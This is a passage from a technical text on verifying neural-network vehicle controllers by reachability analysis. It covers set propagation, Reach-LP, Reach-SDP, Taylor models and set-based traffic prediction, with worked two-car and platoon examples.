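Once the verifier has bounded the controller's action, it can compute where the vehicles may go next. Most methods do this one step at a time, a scheme that Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *POLAR-Express*, call set propagation. For an initial set that lies outside U, the procedure is:

1. Set k = 0 and E(0) = X₀.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can take from the states in E(k).
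3. Apply the vehicle model f to E(k), those actions and every disturbance in W.
4. Enclose the result in a set of a convenient shape, such as a box. This is E(k+1).
5. If E(k+1) touches U, stop with the verdict "unknown".
6. Increase k by one. If k = N, stop with the verdict "verified". Otherwise go back to instruction 2.

How tight the result is depends mostly on whether instruction 3 keeps each action paired with its state, and on what instruction 4 discards.

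### Two steps of the two-car example

The policy is exactly a = 0.2(g − 20) + 0.8r over the initial set, where g is in [19, 21] and r is in [−1, 1], so a lies in [−1, 1]. The lead vehicle's acceleration lies in [−1, 0], and the gap must stay at or above 17.8 m for two steps.

Suppose that the verifier keeps only the range of a. After one step it has

g in [19, 21] + 0.5 × [−1, 1] = [18.5, 21.5]

r in [−1, 1] + 0.5 × [−1, 0] − 0.5 × [−1, 1] = [−2, 1.5]

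Over this new box a lies in [−1.9, 1.5], so after two steps

g in [18.5, 21.5] + 0.5 × [−2, 1.5] = [17.5, 22.25]

r in [−2, 1.5] + 0.5 × [−1, 0] − 0.5 × [−1.9, 1.5] = [−3.25, 2.45]

The computed gap reaches down to 17.5 m, so the verdict is unknown. But the calculation includes behaviour that the policy never shows. To reach r = −2, a car that is closing at 1 m/s would have to accelerate at 1 m/s², whereas the policy brakes at 0.6 to 1 m/s² whenever r = −1. Substituting the formula for a into the vehicle model removes these cases:

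r' = r + 0.5a_lead − 0.5(0.2(g − 20) + 0.8r) = 0.6r − 0.1(g − 20) + 0.5a_lead

If we apply this update and enclose the result in a new box after each step, r lies in [−1.2, 0.7] after one step. The action then lies in [−1.26, 0.86], so the policy is still linear and the same update applies. After two steps, r lies in [−1.37, 0.57] and g lies in [17.9, 21.85], which verifies the requirement with a margin of 0.1 m.

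These bounds are still slightly loose, because the box after one step contains the corner g = 18.5, r = −1.2, which no run reaches. The gap is 18.5 m only if the car started at 19 m and was closing at 1 m/s, and from there r cannot fall below −1. To reach r = −1.2 the car must start at 21 m. The verifier can avoid such corners by not drawing a box at all. It writes the state after two steps in terms of the starting values g₀ and r₀ and the lead vehicle's two accelerations w₀ and w₁:

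g = 20 + 0.95(g₀ − 20) + 0.8r₀ + 0.25w₀

r = −0.16(g₀ − 20) + 0.31r₀ + 0.3w₀ + 0.5w₁

Now g lies in [18.0, 21.75] and r in [−1.27, 0.47]. Both intervals are exact, since some run reaches each endpoint. The smallest gap comes from the run simulated earlier, which started with a gap of 19 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s behind a lead vehicle that kept braking. We had only guessed that this run was the worst case, and this calculation proves it for two steps.

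| Calculation | r after one step (m/s) | r after two steps (m/s) | g after two steps (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action independent of state | [−2, 1.5] | [−3.25, 2.45] | [17.5, 22.25] | Unknown |
| Policy substituted, new box at each step | [−1.2, 0.7] | [−1.37, 0.57] | [17.9, 21.85] | Verified |
| All links kept over both steps | [−1.2, 0.7] | [−1.27, 0.47] | [18.0, 21.75] | Verified |

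### Lost dependency and the wrapping effect

The table shows two errors. Lost dependency comes from treating the action as independent of the state, and it reduces the computed gap here by 0.4 m. The wrapping effect comes from enclosing each step's set in a simpler shape, and it reduces the gap by another 0.1 m.

Both errors compound. Let G and R be half the widths of the intervals for g and r. As long as the policy stays linear, the boxes grow according to

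G' = G + 0.5R, R' = 0.1G + 1.4R + 0.25 (action independent of state)

G' = G + 0.5R, R' = 0.1G + 0.6R + 0.25 (policy substituted)

In the long run, the first pair of equations multiplies the box widths by 1.5 at every step, and the second pair multiplies them by 1.1. The boxes keep growing even though the controller is stable. If two runs of the real cars start differently but the lead driver behaves the same in both, the difference between the runs eventually shrinks by about a fifth per step.

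In the true update, the term −0.1(g − 20) makes a car that is too close drop back. An interval calculation adds the widths of the terms regardless of sign, so this correction increases the uncertainty and the set grows.

Tighter bounds on the network would not fix this. The update g' = g + 0.5r does not contain the action, and the interval for r is at least 0.5 m/s wide because the lead driver may or may not brake. So the interval for the gap widens by at least 0.25 m at every step, even if each box is as small as possible. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note more generally in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that the tightest possible interval bounds on the equations of motion can still leave an error proportional to the size of the initial set.

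Lost dependency is usually the first error to fix. Everett and colleagues isolated it by applying CROWN, the linear relaxation described earlier, to the same network in two ways. The test system was a double integrator, which is a point moving along a line under a commanded acceleration, and the controller had two layers of five ReLU neurons. They compared the area of each computed set with that of the smallest box around simulated states. Over five steps, the excess was 654,556 times the area of that box when they treated the action as independent of the state, and 1,590 times when they kept the link. Keeping the link took no longer. (Such huge ratios are possible because a stabilising controller shrinks the true set almost to a point.)

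### Reach-LP: the relaxation inside the vehicle model

Reach-LP, which Everett and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the link between the state and the action. Its basic form needs a linear vehicle model, x' = Ax + Ba + c + w, where A and B are known matrices and c is a known vector. CROWN bounds the action from below and above on E(k) with two linear functions of the state.

To find the largest value that a state variable can take at the next step, Reach-LP looks at how the action affects that variable. If more action increases it, Reach-LP inserts the upper function for a, and otherwise the lower one. The bound on the next value is then a linear function of the current state, m·x + n, where n already includes the worst disturbance and the worst measurement error. Over a box with centre x̄ and half-widths ε₁, ε₂ and so on, its maximum is

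m·x̄ + n + |m₁|ε₁ + |m₂|ε₂ + …

In the two-car example, increasing the ego acceleration a lowers the relative speed r, so the lower bound on the next r is computed from the upper function for a. On the wide set of the previous section, that function was a ≤ 0.3 + 0.177(g − 20) + 0.708r. The resulting bound of −2.385 m/s is what one step of Reach-LP computes.

If E(k) is a polytope (a set with flat faces) but not a box, Reach-LP solves a linear program for each bound. On boxes, the formula and the linear program give the same sets, but the formula was faster in the double-integrator test, taking 0.017 s compared with 0.229 s for the linear program.

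Reach-LP can also enclose its results in polytopes. The user chooses the directions of the faces, and the computing time grows in proportion to their number. Everett and colleagues found that more faces gave tighter sets, and they note that a good choice of directions would improve the results further. In the two-car example, a good choice nearly removes the wrapping effect. Instead of r, let the verifier bound the combination s = 2(g − 20) + 5r. The updates become

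g' − 20 = 0.8(g − 20) + 0.1s

s' = −0.1(g − 20) + 0.8s + 2.5a_lead

Apart from the lead driver's contribution, the larger of the two widths now shrinks by at least a tenth per step. The enclosing shape is a parallelogram, which has no more sides than a box, and it gives the exact minimum gap of 18.0 m after two steps. The directions of its sides come from the policy's linear formula. A network that behaves differently in different regions may have no single set of directions that works as well everywhere.

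Real actuators have limits, and these need some care. Everett and colleagues add the limits to the network as extra ReLU neurons, one inside the other. Written in that form, the two-car policy is

a = 2 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(z + 2))

This is the same function as before, but if both neurons have a lower line of slope 0, the bounds on a over the wide set are exactly −2 and 2. The earlier form gave −2.6 and 2.6 with the same slopes. Two networks that always produce the same action can therefore have different bounds, so rewriting a network before verifying it can tighten the bounds.

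Reach-LP scales well. It took 0.11 s to bound a six-variable drone model over 12 steps, with noise in the drone's motion and sensors, and about 25 s to bound a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station. Both models are linear in the controller's action. A car that steers is harder to bound, as explained below.

### Reach-SDP: quadratic constraints

Reach-SDP, a method from 2020, also analyses the network and the vehicle together, but with a tighter relaxation. According to Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, the method describes the nonlinear parts of the loop with quadratic constraints and then solves a semidefinite program. This is an optimisation problem whose unknowns include a symmetric matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues.

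A ReLU with input s and output p satisfies three conditions, which together define it exactly:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ s, p(p − s) = 0

The last condition contains products of unknowns, which make the problem hard to solve. The relaxation replaces each product with an entry of a matrix. If the entries are actual products, the matrix has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The semidefinite program keeps the eigenvalue condition but drops the rank condition, which gives an over-approximation that standard solvers can compute.

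Quadratic constraints can also link two neurons, which the separate straight lines of CROWN cannot do. When its input rises, a ReLU's output rises by at most the same amount. The outputs p and q of two neurons with inputs s and t therefore satisfy

(p − q)(p − q − (s − t)) ≤ 0

In the original form of the two-car policy, the inputs are z + 2 and z − 2, which always differ by 4. The constraint then keeps p − q between 0 and 4, so a = −2 + p − q lies between −2 and 2. This is the exact range, which no choice of slopes in the previous section could give.

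The price is computing time. Everett and colleagues wrote their own Python version of Reach-SDP and ran it on the double integrator. The results date from 2021, so they say more about the relative merits of the methods than about today's speeds:

| Method | Time (s) | Excess area (multiple of the box around simulated states) |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, action independent of state | 0.023 | 654,556 |
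| Simulation-guided intervals, action independent of state | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 parts | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 parts | 670.26 | 12 |

Reach-SDP's sets were almost eight times tighter than Reach-LP's by this measure, but took about 2,500 times as long to compute. Splitting the initial set into 16 pieces and running Reach-LP on each gave tighter sets than Reach-SDP gave on the whole set, in a small fraction of the time. That system had only two state variables. With eight, halving each variable's interval already gives 256 pieces, so the advantage may not carry over to traffic.

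The difference in running time between Reach-SDP and Reach-LP grows with network depth. With ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took over 800 s and Reach-LP less than 0.75 s. Everett and colleagues add that only Reach-LP guarantees bounds for the worst-case noise. This matters for driving because the lead driver's choices enter the model as a disturbance.

### Taylor models

Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, as described so far, compute a new set at every step without keeping track of how its states depend on the initial state. Taylor models preserve this dependence. A Taylor model of a function f on a given domain is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. The polynomial approximates how the result depends on the inputs, and the interval bounds the approximation error.

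Take a car whose speed v lies between 9 and 11 m/s and whose heading θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 radians. Write v = 10 + e₁ and θ = 0.1e₂, with e₁ and e₂ in [−1, 1]. The car's sideways speed is v sin θ. In this range sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.0002, so

v sin θ lies in e₂ + 0.1e₁e₂ + [−0.002, 0.002]

An interval calculation bounds the sideways speed to [−1.1, 1.1] m/s, and the range of the polynomial is about the same. But the polynomial also encodes that the car drifts left only if it points left. If the controller steers against the heading error at the next step, the verifier can use this relationship to cancel part of the drift. It can't do this with the interval, which doesn't relate sideways speed to heading.

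For a differential equation, the software looks for a polynomial p in the initial state and time, together with an interval I. It substitutes p + I into the integral form of the equation. If the result lies inside p + I, the true solution does too. If not, the software enlarges the interval or shortens the time step.

Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, treating activations much as the polynomial-zonotope methods do. The action then becomes a polynomial in the initial state, which the vehicle model can use directly. If the vehicle model is linear and the policy stays in one linear piece, p has degree one and I is zero, so this method reproduces the two-step calculation that kept all the links.

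According to Zhang, Ruan and Xu, Verisig (2019) converts the whole network into additional differential equations and passes them to Flow\*, an existing Taylor-model tool. The conversion uses the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation, so it works only for networks whose activations satisfy such equations.

The intervals I still accumulate errors from step to step, and the polynomials take a lot of computation when there are many variables. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that POLAR-Express was faster and gave tighter sets than six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables. That comparison predates 2025, and one of the six tools, CORA, has changed since then.

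Their explanation is that five of the other tools mainly bound ranges, which loses accuracy when the vehicle model is nonlinear or the initial set is large. They expect range-based tools to do well too when the set is small and the model is simple. An analyst with a nearly linear car-following problem may therefore gain little from Taylor models.

### Several steps in one problem

Another way to avoid wrapping is to analyse a later step without computing a set at every step in between. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) does this by copying the loop once for each time step and joining the copies into a single optimisation problem. It keeps a ReLU network exact and relaxes the nonlinear vehicle model, whereas Reach-LP relaxes the network and keeps its linear vehicle model exact.

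One method first breaks each equation of motion into simple operations, such as a sine, a logarithm or a sum. It rewrites a product xy as exp(log x + log y), after shifting x and y so that both are positive. It then bounds each curve above and below with connected straight segments. The resulting model is piecewise linear, so a solver for mixed-integer linear programs can search it for a run that violates the requirement. If no such run exists, the original model also meets the requirement. If the solver finds one, someone has to replay it in the original model, because the violation may come only from the approximation.

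Each copy of the network shares its state variables with the copy before it, so the solver never combines the gap from one run with the speed from another. However, the encoding grows with the horizon. The cruise controller in the competition has 100 neurons and makes 50 decisions in five seconds, so a full encoding would need up to 5,000 binary variables for the network alone. Sidrane and colleagues therefore also use a mixed scheme, which computes explicit sets along the way but keeps the links between variables over several steps.

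DeepNNC, the method that Zhang, Ruan and Xu propose, looks only at the simulated outcome. The state at a chosen time is a function φ of the initial state. If φ never changes faster than some constant L per unit of the initial state, then a few simulations bound it everywhere. Between two starting points a distance d apart, with outcomes φ₁ and φ₂, the function cannot fall below

(φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − Ld/2

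If the initial relative speed in the two-car example is fixed at −1 m/s and the lead vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², starting gaps of 19 and 21 m become 18.0 and 19.9 m after two steps. With L = 1.2, the formula gives a lower bound of 17.75 m, just under the threshold. DeepNNC would then simulate a third start, near 19.2 m, and apply the formula on both sides of it. This raises the bound to 17.97 m, enough to meet the threshold.

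The method works for any network and vehicle model with such a constant, and it avoids the wrapping effect because it computes no intermediate sets. In tests from 2023, it was on average 37 times faster than Sherlock, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 768 times faster than ReachNN\*, which all use Taylor models.

When several starting values are uncertain, DeepNNC nests one search inside another, so ten simulations per value would mean 10⁸ simulations for eight values. The proof is also valid only if L is large enough. The constant that Zhang, Ruan and Xu derive on paper grows exponentially with time, and the software estimates local constants to converge faster. If an estimate is too small, the computed bound can exclude states that the car reaches.

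### Motion between control instants

Most of the calculations so far describe the cars only at the moments when the controller acts. In between, the vehicle keeps moving under the last action. If t(k) is the time of decision k, the state follows

dx/dt = f(x, π(o(x(t(k))))) until t(k+1)

where f now gives a rate of change and the action depends on the state at the last decision.

Like the two cars at the junction, cars in a single lane can come closer between two decisions than at either of them. Suppose that the gap is closing but the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle. The gap then shrinks, reaches a minimum and grows again, possibly within one control period. With constant accelerations over T seconds, it can dip below its values at both ends by at most

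(a_lead − a)T²/8

For the two-car example, with a difference of at most 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, this is about 0.06 m, less than the 0.1 m to spare in the calculation with boxes.

Tools for continuous motion therefore compute a flowpipe, a set that covers every moment of a time interval. Xie and Alanwar explain how to extend a proof about a step-by-step formula to continuous motion. The analyst must bound the difference between the formula and the true solution at the end of each step and add that bound to the set, so that the proof holds at the decision times. Another enclosure must cover the times in between. Their own proofs omit both steps. This is fair when comparing two methods on the same formula, but a safety case for a real car would need both.

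### Interaction-aware intervals and steering

Jafarpour and colleagues work in continuous time and keep computation to a minimum. They describe a box by the lower and upper limits of each state variable and write a differential equation for each limit. This doubles the number of equations, but solving the system once gives a box for every moment.

To find how fast a limit moves, the method needs to look only at states on that face of the box. If the two-car policy reacted continuously and stayed in its linear range, the lower limits would follow

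dg_low/dt = r_low

dr_low/dt = −1 − 0.2(g_high − 20) − 0.8r_low

with two similar equations for the upper limits. The last term uses r_low itself, because every state on that face has this relative speed. So the method preserves part of the controller's correcting effect although it works with plain intervals. It doesn't escape the wrapping effect, though. In the long run the widths in this example grow by about 22 per cent per second, almost the same as for the step-by-step boxes with the policy substituted.

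How much the method preserves depends on when it combines the network's bounds with the vehicle model. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which x₂ changes at the rate x₁ − 2x₂ + u, and the controller sets u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. They look for boxes around zero that the system can never leave:

- If u may take any value in its range, no such box exists, although the system is stable with or without the controller.
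- If the method evaluates u separately on each face, it treats x₁ and −3x₁ as unrelated. It then proves that the system stays in the box if the box is at most 1.25 times as wide in x₁ as in x₂.
- If the method first adds the terms to get −2x₁ − 5x₂, the limit rises to 2.5 times.

In the last two cases, the width in x₁ must also be at least half the width in x₂. They use "interconnection-based" for the face-by-face version and "interaction-based" for the version that adds first.

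For a linear vehicle model, the interaction-based version is the same as Reach-LP's formula for boxes. Jafarpour and colleagues still report better results than Reach-LP on a double integrator, in figures that also predate 2025. Their tool ReachMM reached a final area of 0.0099 in 1.8 s, while Reach-LP with a uniform grid took 3.1 s to reach 0.010. At quicker settings, ReachMM reached 0.062 in 0.10 s and Reach-LP reached 0.15 in 0.21 s. Since the one-step formula is the same, the gain probably comes from ReachMM splitting sets more selectively.

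The interaction-based version is more useful for steering, where the vehicle model is nonlinear. Reach-LP made the drone model linear by treating the tangents of the tilt angles as the actions. The same substitution does not make the bicycle model linear, because the heading changes at the rate (v/L) tan δ. Even if the controller output tan δ directly, the model would still multiply it by the speed v.

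Jafarpour and colleagues instead bound the derivatives of the vehicle model over the current box. From these bounds and one corner of the box, the method builds linear functions that enclose the model, then combines them with the network's linear bounds before computing any interval. It can repeat this from other corners and intersect the results.

The test used a bicycle model whose controller, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, steers around a circular obstacle. It covered 1.5 s of driving from starting positions within a square 10 cm wide. Treating the action as independent was fastest and least accurate. The interconnection-based version was clearly more accurate and only slightly slower. The interaction-based version took longer and was tighter at first, but it lost this advantage later because derivative bounds become loose as the box grows. Changing one variable at a time,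 so that some derivatives need bounds only on part of the box, made the interaction-based version much more accurate with little extra computing time.

The simpler interconnection-based version was enough for the cruise-control benchmark. With the same range of initial gaps as in the 2026 competition, the computed distance stayed above the required distance for the full five seconds. For both the bicycle and the cruise controller, Jafarpour and colleagues used Euler steps to solve the equations for the limits. Their theorem concerns the exact solution, so a complete proof about continuous motion would also have to bound the Euler error.

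## Accounting for the other vehicles

The proof for the two-car example assumes that the lead driver never brakes harder than 1 m/s². The smallest gap after two steps is 18.25 + 0.25w₀ metres, where w₀ is the lead vehicle's acceleration during the first step. So the requirement of 17.8 m holds if the lead driver brakes at up to 1.8 m/s². Drivers sometimes brake harder than that, and the requirement then fails.

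Analysts make one of four kinds of assumption about other vehicles. One is that the other vehicle follows a fixed script, as in the cruise-control benchmark, where the lead car always receives the same braking command. The proof then covers only that scripted behavior. Another is that the other vehicle runs a known policy, so the analyst can compute its actions in the same way as the ego vehicle's. This suits a line of identical automated cars, but it gives no guarantee near a human driver.

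The analyst can also assume that other vehicles may do anything their tyres and engines allow. A safety proof under this assumption holds even if another driver is trying to cause a crash, but attempts to find one seldom succeed. The remaining option is to assume that other vehicles may do anything traffic rules allow. The proof then shows that no collision happens unless someone else breaks one of the listed rules.

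| Assumption about the lead vehicle | Its acceleration (m/s²) | Smallest gap after two steps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Script: it keeps its speed | 0 | 18.25 |
| Known policy: the ego's controller, behind another car, with the same initial ranges | −1 to 1 in the first step | 18.00 |
| Physical limits on a dry road | −8 to 8 | 16.25 |
| Traffic rules | −8 to 8 | 16.25 |

The last two rows agree because traffic rules allow a driver to brake hard in an emergency and require the car behind to keep enough distance. The example policy never brakes harder than 2 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 100 m to stop, while a lead vehicle braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m, so the ego car would have to start at least 75 m behind, and better verification cannot reduce that gap. Traffic rules are more useful for vehicles that are beside the ego car, coming towards it or crossing its path.

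### How SPOT builds an occupancy set

Many prediction methods assign probabilities to what other drivers may do. Althoff and Magdici point out in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that these methods can estimate the risk of a collision but can't prove that a manoeuvre is free of one. Set-based prediction instead computes another vehicle's occupancy, the whole area its body could cover during a short time interval. If the ego car's planned path never touches any occupancy, the plan is safe under the assumptions made.

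Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, present an open-source tool for this. SPOT combines three simple descriptions of each vehicle. One uses only a limit on acceleration, in any direction. A vehicle at position p with velocity v must then be inside a circle after t seconds:

centre: p + vt, radius: ½a_max t²

The circle's centre is where the vehicle would be if it kept its velocity. Koschi and Althoff set the maximum acceleration, a_max, to 8 m/s², about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The radius is then 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three. To cover a time interval, SPOT encloses the circles at the interval's start and end, and everything between them, in a six-cornered polygon. It then enlarges the polygon by half the vehicle's length and width.

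Another description assumes that the vehicle stays in lanes that run in its direction, does not reverse and does not exceed the speed limit by more than 20 per cent. Above a certain speed, engine power also limits its acceleration to a value inversely proportional to its speed. SPOT finds the furthest point the vehicle could reach by following the inside edge of each bend and jumping across the lane where the road starts to bend the other way. No real car can drive such a short path, so the computed point is never nearer than the true one.

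Each description contains every movement that satisfies the assumptions, so their intersection does too. For a car travelling at 30 m/s on a road without a speed limit, the circle after three seconds extends from 54 to 126 m ahead and 36 m to each side. If engine power limits acceleration above 7 m/s, the car can travel at most 98 m. The lane description also excludes the area beside the road.

The last description is a rule about merging, which SPOT uses to subtract an area from the occupancy. A driver in the next lane may not cut in so closely that the ego car could not stop in time. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, the following vehicle has speed v_f and reaction time δ, and the vehicle ahead has speed v_p, the required distance is

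(v_f² − v_p²)/(2a_max) + v_f δ

For an ego car at 33 m/s and a merging car at 27 m/s, the safe distance is 32.4 m with a reaction time of 0.3 s. Humans take about one second to react, but Koschi and Althoff use the shorter time because the subtracted area must never be larger than the law requires, or the prediction would leave out a legal manoeuvre.

### Why the sets block the road

Physical limits alone are almost useless in dense traffic. Two cars 2 m wide, driving side by side at the same speed in lanes whose centres are 3.5 m apart, have 1.5 m between them. A sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² closes that gap in 0.61 s.

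The ego car can't plan around the other car's circle of reachable positions. Its own reachable positions fill a circle of the same size, shifted 3.5 m sideways. After two seconds both circles have a radius of 16 m, and the other car's circle, widened by the dimensions of both cars, covers nearly all of the ego car's. Only a thin crescent on the far side remains uncovered, and the ego car can reach it only by accelerating away at the limit of its tyres, which would take it off the road.

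*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) makes the same objection to worst-case prediction in general, that it guarantees safety but tends to be so conservative that planning fails. Koschi and Althoff address this problem by using rules that remove much of the predicted area and by proving safety only for the first few seconds of a longer plan, with a verified fallback manoeuvre in case the next part can't be proved safe.

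Vehicles that the sensors can't see have larger predicted occupancies. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) places imaginary road users, called phantoms, at the edge of the visible area. A phantom car may have any speed from zero to the maximum that the rules allow there, so its occupancy covers whatever might emerge. At a simulated city junction with a sensor range of 33 m, the method created 3 phantom vehicles, 2 phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms. In a proof about a learned controller, a hidden vehicle would be part of the state, but the network would not observe it until it came into view.

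### What a proof under traffic rules guarantees

The 2020 method uses eleven constraints. Some are physical, such as limits on acceleration and turning, and the others come mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, such as priority at junctions and the ban on driving against the traffic. Under these constraints, the method guarantees that the ego car does not cause an accident, a property Koschi and Althoff call legal safety. They argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, because another driver can always run into the back of the car, and that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none.

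This position is reasonable, but it leaves out crashes caused by someone else breaking a rule. SPOT reduces this weakness by monitoring each road user separately. As soon as one breaks a rule, the tool drops that rule for that road user, whose occupancy grows, leaving the ego car less room. The next plan takes the violation into account, but the plan the car is already following was proved safe on the assumption that the road user would obey the rule. If no evasive path exists by then, Koschi and Althoff hold the other driver responsible for the collision.

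They tested the method in a BMW on four drives of 17 km each near Munich in March 2019. The software predicted the movements of detected road users 163,715 times and those of phantoms 211,863 times, over 29,818 planning steps. These are some of the corrections it had to make:

| Assumption | Share of predictions that needed a correction |
|---|---|
| Vehicles stay within 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
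| Vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% |
| Vehicles stay in permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrians accelerate by at most 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | 31.07% |

Most of these corrections came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, such as a missing cycle lane. One vehicle's acceleration limit rose to 15.14 m/s², almost twice what tyres on a dry road normally allow, so a faulty measurement is the likely cause. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often people break the law. Dropping a rule still enlarges the occupancy, even if nobody broke it.

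The planner usually found a collision-free path, even in crowded traffic. In one of the few failures, the map did not record that the ego car had right of way, so the prediction allowed an oncoming vehicle to cross the ego car's lane. The car did not drive the planned paths. The prediction ran live in the car, but Koschi and Althoff ran the planner on the recordings afterwards because they did not yet have official approval. The test shows that the occupancies leave enough room to drive, but not that a car following the plans would avoid collisions.

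In earlier studies with recorded data, the predictions contained every path that 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians actually took. This supports the chosen limits but does not prove them.

### Occupancy sets and a controller that reacts

SPOT checks a path that a planner has already fixed. A learned policy has no fixed path, so the analyst has to include each relevant vehicle in the closed loop, as the two-car example does with the lead car. The analyst can still use the assumptions behind an occupancy set to decide which accelerations W should contain.

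One could instead compute one reachable set for the ego car over everything it might observe and another for the other car, then compare them at each step. This is sound but loses the dependence between the two cars' motions. In the two-car example, the lowest computed relative speed after two steps becomes −1.47 m/s instead of −1.27 m/s, because the calculation no longer accounts for the ego car braking in response to the lead car's first action.

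The other vehicles also influence each other. Koschi and Althoff note in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* that their earlier rule-based predictions neglect this, so a car behind a stopped lorry could appear to drive through it. Leaving out interaction keeps the proof sound, since it only adds impossible behaviour. It also lets the tool predict each vehicle separately, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. Koschi and Althoff's 2020 method can add interaction as an optional last step, but they left it out of their experiments.

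### Three cars, jointly or separately

Suppose a third car follows the ego car in the two-car example and runs the same policy. Let h be the gap between them and u the ego car's speed minus the third car's speed. The initial ranges are the same as before, with h in [19, 21] and u in [−1, 1]. Both followers stay in the linear part of the policy, so a joint calculation gives, after two steps,

u = −0.16(h₀ − 20) + 0.31u₀ + 0.12(g₀ − 20) + 0.53r₀ + 0.2w₀

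The range of u is [−1.32, 1.12].

A separate calculation starts with the first two cars. It finds that the ego car's acceleration lies in [−1, 1] during the first step and in [−1.1, 0.7] during the second. The verifier then treats these intervals as disturbances for the third car:

u = −0.16(h₀ − 20) + 0.31u₀ + 0.3a₀ + 0.5a₁

The range is again [−1.32, 1.12]. Separating the cars does not widen it here because the ego car's hardest braking in both steps occurs in the same run, which starts with a small, closing gap behind a braking lead car. Combining the lowest a₀ with the lowest a₁ therefore adds no impossible case. This remains true for four steps. At the fifth, the separate interval is about 0.04 m/s too wide at each end, because by then braking in the first step and braking in later steps change u in opposite directions.

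Analyzing the cars separately loses more precision when the requirement combines variables from several cars. If the ego car leaves the lane, the third car is then following the lead car, and their relative speed, r + u, matters. After two steps, a joint calculation gives [−2.35, 1.35] for r + u, while adding the separate intervals for r and u gives [−2.59, 1.59]. The second interval is wider because adding them separately doesn't account for the fact that a large initial gap in front of the ego car lowers r but raises u.

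The shape of the sets also matters. If the verifier encloses the reachable states in a new box after every step, the joint and separate calculations both give [−1.5, 1.3] for u, because a box doesn't preserve the dependencies between the cars' states.

Separate proofs can also cover any number of cars. The third car's gap after two steps is

h = 20 + 0.95(h₀ − 20) + 0.8u₀ + 0.25a₀

Since a₀ is at least −1, the gap is at least 18.0 m. The third car's first acceleration also lies in [−1, 1], so the same bound holds for a fourth car behind it, and for every later car if all start in the same ranges. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. One proof shows that a car is safe if the car ahead stays within certain limits, and another shows that each car stays within them. Without the second proof, the analyst would have to allow the ego car's full acceleration range of ±2 m/s².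 The gap could then fall to 17.75 m, which violates the requirement.

### A platoon of nine cars

Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply separate calculation to a platoon, a line of automated cars that follow each other closely. The state of each car consists of its distance error e (the actual minus the desired distance to the car ahead), its speed v and its acceleration α. For car i,

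de_i/dt = v_(i−1) − v_i, dv_i/dt = α_i, dα_i/dt = (a_i − α_i)/τ

Here a_i is the commanded acceleration and τ is the engine's time constant. The first car follows an imaginary one that drives at the platoon's reference speed.

Treating the platoon as one large system would ignore the fact that each car responds only to its neighbours, in this case the car ahead. Gates and colleagues therefore rewrite the equations for each car. They put the car's state and its neighbours' states into one list x̃. If a car has a separate network for each neighbour, they place these networks side by side in a single larger one, which copies the car's own state to each part and adds up the results. Two more ReLU layers apply the limits on acceleration. The next state is then

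x' = Ãx̃ + B·(limited network output) + w

where à and B are known matrices and w is a known external input. This is a linear vehicle model with one network, so Reach-SDP, described earlier, can handle it after small changes. For each face of the new set, a semidefinite program finds the smallest offset h that satisfies

Δ + Θ + Ψ(h) ⪯ 0

The matrix Δ describes the box of current states, Θ describes the network, and Ψ(h) describes the proposed face. The sign ⪯ means that their sum has no positive eigenvalues. For every combination of states and neuron values that can occur, the terms from Δ and Θ are zero or positive. The term from Ψ(h) must then be zero or negative, so the next state lies on the permitted side of the face. A box in three variables has six faces, so each car needs six such programs per step.

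Gates and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 15 neurons to imitate a conventional optimising controller. They computed sets for nine cars over five steps of 0.1 s. The cars started at 19.95 to 20.05 m/s, within 0.1 m of the desired distance, and the reference speed dropped by 2 m/s. Gates and colleagues measured computing times for one to five cars:

| Cars | Separate calculation (s) | Joint calculation (s) |
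|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 |
| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 |

The joint calculation for five cars took more than eleven hours. It is slower than solving a separate program for each car mainly because its matrix is larger. The joint matrix for five cars has about 175 rows, compared with about 40 for one car, and the time needed to solve a semidefinite program rises steeply with matrix size. The separate programs can also run in parallel.

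Gates and colleagues report that both methods produced the same bounds, but they give no numbers to compare. Identical bounds are plausible if both methods used boxes, for the reason given in the three-car example. Methods that keep links between cars over several steps could produce different bounds.

They also extended the method to uncertain vehicle models. If the true matrices lie between a few known extremes, it is enough to impose the inequality at every combination of extremes. They tested this with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, which is larger than it sounds because the model multiplies the speed itself by the uncertain matrix. At 20 m/s, this allows an unexplained change of 0.2 m/s in each step, equivalent to an acceleration of 2 m/s². The computed sets grew accordingly. The times in the table are for the version without this uncertainty.

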